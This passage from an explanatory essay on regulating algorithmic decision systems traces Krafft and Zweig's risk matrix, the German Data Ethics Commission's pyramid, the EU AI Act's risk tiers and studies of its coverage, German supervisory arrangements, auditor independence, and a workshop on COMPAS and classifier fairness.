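
This changes the vertical axis, which now shows the scope for agency loss. It depends on four questions:

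- Can people choose another system and switch easily?
- Can they judge from the output whether the system serves them well?
- Is the system complex enough to learn rules that nobody foresaw?
- Does it act without a human check?

The second question is the most useful addition. The 2019 version relied on competition and appeals, but people look for a second opinion only if they suspect the first was wrong. Unlike a customer who knows whether she likes a shirt, a rejected applicant can't tell whether the software treated her fairly, however many other employers there are.

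Krafft and colleagues then match a form of accountability to each class:

| Class | Form of accountability | Example in the 2020 article |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Market: dissatisfied people go elsewhere | Clothes sent on approval |
| 1 | Outcome: an overseer tests the overall results | Advertisements in a search engine |
| 2 | Objectives: an overseer checks what the system optimises | Selection of job applicants; filtering on social networks |
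| 3 | Process: an overseer examines data, training and decisions | Detection of breast cancer in medical images |
| 4 | No use | Autonomous weapons and political microtargeting, as disputed cases |

Accountability for objectives plays little part in the usual theory because nobody can inspect a manager's real intentions. An overseer of software, however, can examine the training data and the statistical model, or use special tests to verify that a system has a required property. The authors conclude that class 2 systems do not need the full examination of the process that they might demand of a human decision-maker.

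Even the full examination in class 3 cannot settle which standard a system should meet. Krafft and colleagues return to the example of reoffending, where someone must decide how much worse it is to detain a harmless person than to release a dangerous one. The right quality measure depends on that decision, and they cite other researchers who want the people affected to take part in it.

### Who decides where a system belongs?

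Krafft and Zweig admit that a system's placement depends on who is judging it. The Chinese government would put its citizen score much further to the left, because it expects great benefits for society. Krafft and Zweig propose a workshop in which all important parties place the system together and largely agree in the end. They list consumer advocates, social media companies, start-ups, politicians and legal scholars as participants.

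A workshop can bring out harms that one expert would miss, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest. A company saves money if its product is put in a lower risk class, and a procedure that aims for agreement gives the company bargaining power. Krafft and Zweig do not say who makes the final decision if the participants still disagree. They describe the matrix as a first attempt, and their most urgent recommendation is to test whether it is useful.

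The 2020 article makes the boundaries even less definite. Krafft and colleagues write that a risk matrix should not set hard thresholds, because tolerance of risk depends on social values and regulators must examine each case. Their own examples illustrate the difficulty. Election advertising was in class 3 in 2019, and a year later they mentioned political microtargeting in class 4 as a practice that some people wanted to ban. This flexibility suits a framework for discussion but would cause trouble in law, because a company has to know whether it must hand over its training data.

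The vzbv, the federation that had commissioned the report, wanted firmer rules. Its position paper *Algorithmenkontrolle* (May 2019) adopts the graded classes, citing Krafft and Zweig, and also draws on a second expert report, by the legal scholar Mario Martini. The vzbv wants legislators to set criteria for which systems need regulation, and to make these concrete with non-exhaustive lists of relevant and irrelevant uses. It concedes that such lists can go out of date when a system or its purpose changes. If there is reason to suspect a risk, the operator would have to assess the consequences.

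The federation went further than its experts by calling for approval before market entry in particularly sensitive fields such as health and automated driving. It also wanted supervisory authorities to have full access to any ADM system at all times, whereas Krafft and Zweig would grant access step by step. Full access would solve the problem of hidden harms in class 0 if the authorities had the staff to use it.

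### The Data Ethics Commission's pyramid

On 23 October 2019 the German government's Data Ethics Commission presented a report with 75 recommendations. The report also sorts algorithmic systems into five levels, numbered 1 to 5 and drawn as a "criticality pyramid". According to the law firm Clifford Chance's summary, *Gutachten der Datenethikkommission* (2019), the requirements grow with the potential harm of the use. For systems at the top level, the Commission recommends a complete or partial ban.

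Both schemes have the same number of levels, consider how a system is used, and ban systems at the top level. The pyramid ranks systems only by potential harm, while the matrix treats the chance of reassessment as a separate dimension. The Commission also suggested that authorities might examine and approve systems with considerable potential for harm in advance. This is closer to the vzbv's position than to that of Krafft and Zweig, who relied on disclosure and access for overseers.

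The dates would have allowed the Commission to use the matrix. Krafft and Zweig's report is dated 22 January 2019, and FIfF describes a retreat in July 2019 at which the Commission debated its draft recommendations intensively. The matrix could plausibly have reached the Commission through two of its members, Martini and Klaus Müller, who then headed the vzbv. This doesn't prove influence, because graded regulation was already familiar from finance and environmental policy, and Martini had proposed risk classes of his own. Krafft and colleagues claim no credit for the pyramid in their 2020 article and do not mention the Commission. A citation documents the vzbv's use of the matrix, but the Commission's use is only inferred from resemblance, timing and shared contacts. Confirming it would require a citation in the Commission's report or a statement from a participant.

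Critics of the pyramid raised objections that also apply to the matrix. In the Science Media Center's *Abschlussbericht der Datenethikkommission* (2019), a collection of expert reactions, a professor of media and algorithms at Paderborn supported regulation by risk but doubted that five simple levels could capture differences in data, setting, users and people affected. The professor noted that the Commission had added special requirements for courts and for services that select news. An information systems researcher at Münster asked who would set the levels, whether that process would be democratic, and whether inspectors should examine the algorithm or the data. Krafft and Zweig answer the last question well, because they cover the algorithm, the data and the setting, but they only partly answer the first two.

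A researcher at the Leibniz Institute for Media Research in Hamburg welcomed the Commission's call for an EU regulation on algorithmic systems, but warned that rules covering all sectors might remain very abstract. The warning applies equally to Krafft and Zweig's single law. Their plan to add details for each field would bring back some of the complexity they wanted to avoid.

The German digital industry association Bitkom (2019) said the Commission's proposals for algorithms went too far and warned against a mania for regulation. Bitkom's members would bear much of the cost of regulation, but Krafft and Zweig share the concern about overregulation and use it to justify their lowest class.

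A low class in the matrix doesn't make a system trustworthy, either. In the subtitle of *Kritikalität von KI-Systemen in ihren jeweiligen Anwendungskontexten*, Heesen, Müller-Quade and Wrobel call criticality a necessary but not sufficient building block of trustworthiness. Likewise, an overseer can use the matrix to decide how closely to examine a system, but not to judge whether the system is good.

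## The EU AI Act, Trusted AI and public commentary

The EU made graded regulation binding with the AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. *Tackling problems, harvesting benefits* (Folberth, Jahnel and colleagues, 2022), a review of academic proposals for regulating AI, lists Krafft's 2020 article, the Data Ethics Commission's report and the European Commission's draft of the Act as examples of the risk-based approach. This shows that the matrix was part of the debate around the Act, but not that the drafters used it.

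### The Act's tiers and the risk matrix

The Act sorts AI systems into four tiers:

- **Prohibited:** practices such as social scoring and subliminal manipulation.
- **High-risk:** systems that are legal but carry heavy duties, including documentation and human oversight. Some are part of products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Others have a use that appears in Annex III, a list covering eight areas, among them hiring, education, policing and justice.
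- **Transparency duties:** chatbots, for example, must tell users that they are dealing with an AI.
- **Low-risk:** everything else, for which the Act only encourages voluntary codes of conduct.

General-purpose models, which can serve many ends, have rules of their own.

Like the matrix, the Act classifies systems largely by how people use them. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* (2026) gives the example of shift-planning software, which may be low-risk if it works from expected customer numbers but can easily become high-risk if it uses characteristics of the employees. Some placements in the two schemes also match. Krafft and Zweig put China's citizen score in the worst corner of their chart, and the Act bans social scoring. However, software that selects job applicants was in the middle class of the matrix in 2020 but is high-risk under the Act.

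The Act has no middle level of this kind. In *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act*, Hauer, Krafft and colleagues (2023) criticised the 2021 draft for having no place for systems that need some regulation but pose less risk than the uses in Annex III. Classes 1 and 2 of the matrix would suit such systems.

The vertical axis of the matrix, which shows how easily a person can have a wrong decision reassessed, has only a limited counterpart in the Act. Under Article 7, when the European Commission considers adding a use to Annex III, it must take into account whether people can in practice opt out of the result and how easily it can be corrected or reversed. Companies do not repeat this assessment for their own systems. Hiring software stays on the list no matter how many other employers an applicant could try or how good the appeals procedure is.

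Because legislators drew up the list, the Act settles who decides, which Krafft and Zweig had left to a workshop, but not how to measure risk. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that neither the European Commission's impact assessment nor its later guidelines contain a specific method for calculating it. The matrix also lacks such a method.

### Testing the draft on German AI projects

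In February 2020, two of the 2023 study's four authors spoke to a German parliamentary commission of inquiry about the need to regulate AI. They met strong opposition from people who argued that any regulation would probably go too far. Neither side had numbers, so the team set out to estimate how many German systems the Act would cover.

The sample came from the online database of Plattform Lernende Systeme, a forum funded by the German research ministry. Anyone can describe an AI project in the database. The team received 760 entries in autumn 2019 and discarded 151, mostly because they had no usable description, named no specific application or contained no recognisable AI.

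Krafft and Marc Hauer, both doctoral students in computer science, and the legal scholar Andreas Sesing-Wagenpfeil then classified the rest in batches of 50. Each read the entries alone and chose a tier and the paragraph that justified it, or marked "not sure". If several tiers applied, they used the strictest. After each batch, they met to discuss their differences. They dropped another 74 entries as too vague or duplicated and could not agree on 21, which left 514.

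All three raters had independently chosen the same tier for 311 of the 514 entries, or 60.5%. Random choices in the same overall proportions would have matched in 26% of cases. Hauer and colleagues call the agreement very high, considering that nobody had written the descriptions for a legal analysis. This seems generous, because the raters got slightly less than half of the way from chance to perfect agreement ((0.605 − 0.26) / (1 − 0.26) = 0.47), and the calculation leaves out the 21 entries they never settled.

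At least one rater was unsure about each of 139 entries, and practice did little to reduce their uncertainty. The computer scientists had trouble with the draft's many references to other laws, and the legal scholar had trouble with specialised technology. All three were unsure about the same entry in only three cases, which supports their argument that classification needs both kinds of expertise.

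Most of the 21 unsettled cases depended on unclear terms. The raters could not decide, for instance, whether customers "interact" with an AI when a canteen checkout recognises the dishes on their trays, or whether noise reduction in a hearing aid is a "safety component". appliedAI's *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023) describes similar uncertainty about power grids and railways.

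Three predictive maintenance systems raised a deeper problem. A wrong prediction may endanger nobody as long as the operator keeps its ordinary inspections. But if managers come to trust the software and drop the inspections, it becomes a safety component. The draft did not account for such changes. The socioinformatic analysis that Krafft and Zweig proposed in 2019 would account for them, because it covers how people's behaviour may change.

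### How much would the Act regulate?

Hauer and colleagues found no prohibited systems and classified 31% as high-risk. They write in their abstract that the Act would regulate only about 30% of the systems, but the figure in their results is 38.7% when systems with transparency duties are included.

Medical devices made up 98 of the 160 high-risk entries, and other products covered by safety law another 37. Only 25 entries, less than 5% of the sample, were high-risk because of Annex III, which covers most of the uses Krafft had written about, such as hiring and criminal justice. The database did not systematically include government systems, so it probably undercounts this group. Krafft wrote in his slides of May 2019 that decisions about objects, for example in production, generally need no regulation at the level of the software. The Act is stricter about such decisions because a machine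 that misjudges an object can injure someone.

The appliedAI Institute later carried out a similar study under the final Act. It used a language model to classify 2,451 uses described by 628 German start-ups, had legal experts review the results, and counted each start-up by its riskiest use. It could not classify 69 of the companies.

| | Hauer's team: 2021 draft, 514 projects | appliedAI Institute: final Act, 559 start-ups |
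|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 0 | 0 |
| High-risk | 160 (31.1%) | 142 (25.4%) |
| Transparency duties only | 39 (7.6%) | 147 (26.3%) |
| Low-risk | 315 (61.3%) | 270 (48.3%) |

The samples differ too much for a close comparison, but generative AI probably explains part of the increase in transparency duties. Of the 111 start-ups that worked with generative AI, 66 fell into the tier with those duties.

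Both high-risk shares are well above the 5 to 15% that the European Commission estimated in 2021, yet the two teams drew opposite conclusions. Hauer and colleagues saw no sign of overregulation, partly because Germany already regulated most of their high-risk systems as medical products. The appliedAI Institute for Europe warned that the burden would be larger than planned and recommended delaying the duties. It cited an estimate that a company with 50 employees would pay €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year to make one product comply.

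The percentage of systems that are regulated can't settle this dispute, which also depends on what the duties cost and how much harm they prevent. Hauer and colleagues advise taking their percentages "with a large grain of salt". Companies chose whether to describe their projects, and few would advertise a system that the law might ban.

### The final Act and its delay

The legislators changed the draft after the study. *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025) notes that the final Act treats general-purpose AI as a separate category and makes an exception for some systems that Annex III would otherwise classify as high-risk. Both changes affect the study's percentages. The team had removed entries that described a technology without a specific use, and many of these might now count as general-purpose AI. It also could not apply the exception.

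Krafft and his co-authors commented on some of these changes in March 2023, based on a November 2022 draft. They welcomed the addition of critical digital infrastructure to Annex III and expected the rules on general-purpose AI to solve much of the problem of systems with several uses. They also suggested repeating the study on the final text. Their comments predate the adopted Act, its later delay and the German law, so they don't show what Krafft thinks of any of these.

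The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and the leasing industry's federation Leaseurope gives 2 August 2028 for AI in products. An employer's software for ranking applicants will therefore not be subject to these duties until almost nine years after Krafft and Zweig's report. The amendment also bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. According to AKOS, these bans apply from 2 December 2026.

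### Supervision in Germany

Germany's law implementing the EU AI Act, the KI-MIG, took effect on 29 July 2026. It made the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), which also regulates energy and telecommunications, the main supervisory authority and central complaints office (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). The agency's president, Klaus Müller, headed the vzbv when it commissioned Krafft and Zweig's report.

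Several other authorities share the work. Under the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), the financial regulator BaFin supervises AI in the financial services of the companies it oversees. An independent chamber within the Federal Network Agency covers high-risk systems for policing, migration and justice, but each state chooses the authority for systems its own public bodies use. Since the states run most German courts, a system like COMPAS would usually come under a state authority.

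The law gives the agency less independence in tax matters. If the agency suspects a federal tax authority of breaking the Act, it needs the finance ministry's agreement to use its enforcement powers. If the two don't agree in time, the ministry takes over the case.

The complaints office gives people a single place to complain, and it must tell them which authority will handle their complaint. It helps less with the problem Krafft and colleagues described in 2020. A rejected applicant who cannot tell whether the software treated her fairly has no reason to complain, so the authorities would have to look for unfair treatment themselves.

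### Trusted AI and paid auditing

In May 2019, four months after the report for the vzbv, Krafft was presenting under the names of both Trusted AI and his university. In his slides, he identified Trusted AI as a GmbH, a German limited company, but did not name its other founders, describe its services or discuss what happens when a company pays someone to assess its software.

Paid auditing does not necessarily conflict with Krafft and Zweig's rejection of a general inspection body. They objected to approving software without knowing its social setting, but an auditor can examine one use in one organisation. An auditor invited by the operator may also get training data and internal documents that outside researchers lack. Their objection would still apply to a general seal of approval that was valid wherever a customer installed the product.

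The auditor's independence is harder to secure because the operator chooses the auditor, decides what to examine and may keep an unfavourable report to itself. An auditor who hopes for another contract has a reason to accept the client's preferred quality measure. A report on COMPAS, for example, could truthfully give the AUC for violent reoffending and leave out the much lower PPV. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) points out that no major framework defines acceptable risk in measurable terms, so the law provides no clear pass mark. The people assessed by the software, the "external principals" of Krafft's 2020 article, have no contract with the auditor and may never see the result.

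Without paid auditors, however, there may be no outside check. Folberth and colleagues explain that under the 2021 draft, most providers of high-risk systems would assess themselves, and outside bodies would examine only certain biometric systems and products. *Bounding the Black Box* cites the legal scholar Martin Ebers, who similarly criticizes the Act for letting providers largely certify themselves without independent technical scrutiny. The Act requires the official assessment bodies to be independent of the companies they assess, but this rule doesn't cover audits that companies order voluntarily.

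The disclosure duties in the matrix would reduce the problem. Class 2 allows an overseer to recalculate a system's claimed quality, and that overseer could also check a paid auditor's figures. This would expose a misleading choice of measure, but it would not reveal a report that the operator never released.

### The legal technology workshop

Krafft's slides of May 2019 come from a 90-minute session at a legal technology workshop in Königs Wusterhausen, near Berlin. He began with two people from ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS and asked which would reoffend. The software had rated a young woman with four juvenile misdemeanours at risk level 8 and a man with two armed robberies at level 3, but it was the man who later committed a serious theft.

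Krafft then contrasted two positions of the American Civil Liberties Union. According to his slide, it called in 2011 for careful data analysis to calculate the risk of reoffending, but opposed such analysis in 2019. The contrast shows a shift in opinion but overstates it. For the later position, he cites a July 2018 statement in which more than 100 organisations raised concerns about pretrial risk assessment. An organisation can object to that use without rejecting careful data analysis in general.

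Krafft did not present human judges as a safe alternative. He cited a study of early-release decisions in which judges took fewer risks the longer they had gone without a break. This evidence is in tension with the confidence in experienced judges he had expressed in his thesis.

In the main exercise, participants trained a simple classifier by hand. They received a chart of red and green faces, representing criminals and innocent citizens, and placed a wooden skewer to separate the two groups as well as possible. Every position left some faces on the wrong side, and the best one depended on the weight given to each kind of error. Krafft concluded that society should decide what an AI system optimises.

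The participants then separated the same faces by sex. In this invented example, one line for men and another for women separated criminals from innocent people without error, whereas a single line for everyone classified two female criminals as innocent and two innocent men as criminals. Krafft used this to argue that hiding a protected characteristic from a system does not by itself prevent discrimination, and that the system may need the characteristic to make better decisions. His example makes this look easier than it is, because real data rarely separate so cleanly. His argument also complicates the duties in class 2 of the matrix, where an overseer looks for characteristics that the system may not legally use, because removing them could make the system less fair.

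Krafft also warned that a 40% risk of reoffending describes a group of similar people rather than the person being judged. He called judging someone on this basis "algorithmische Sippenhaftung", roughly guilt by algorithmic kinship. Much the same unfairness arises when a judge relies on experience of similar offenders. Krafft did not reject the software in principle. He thought algorithms could help people make better decisions and perhaps avoid discrimination, but that in 2019 they were often not yet good enough.
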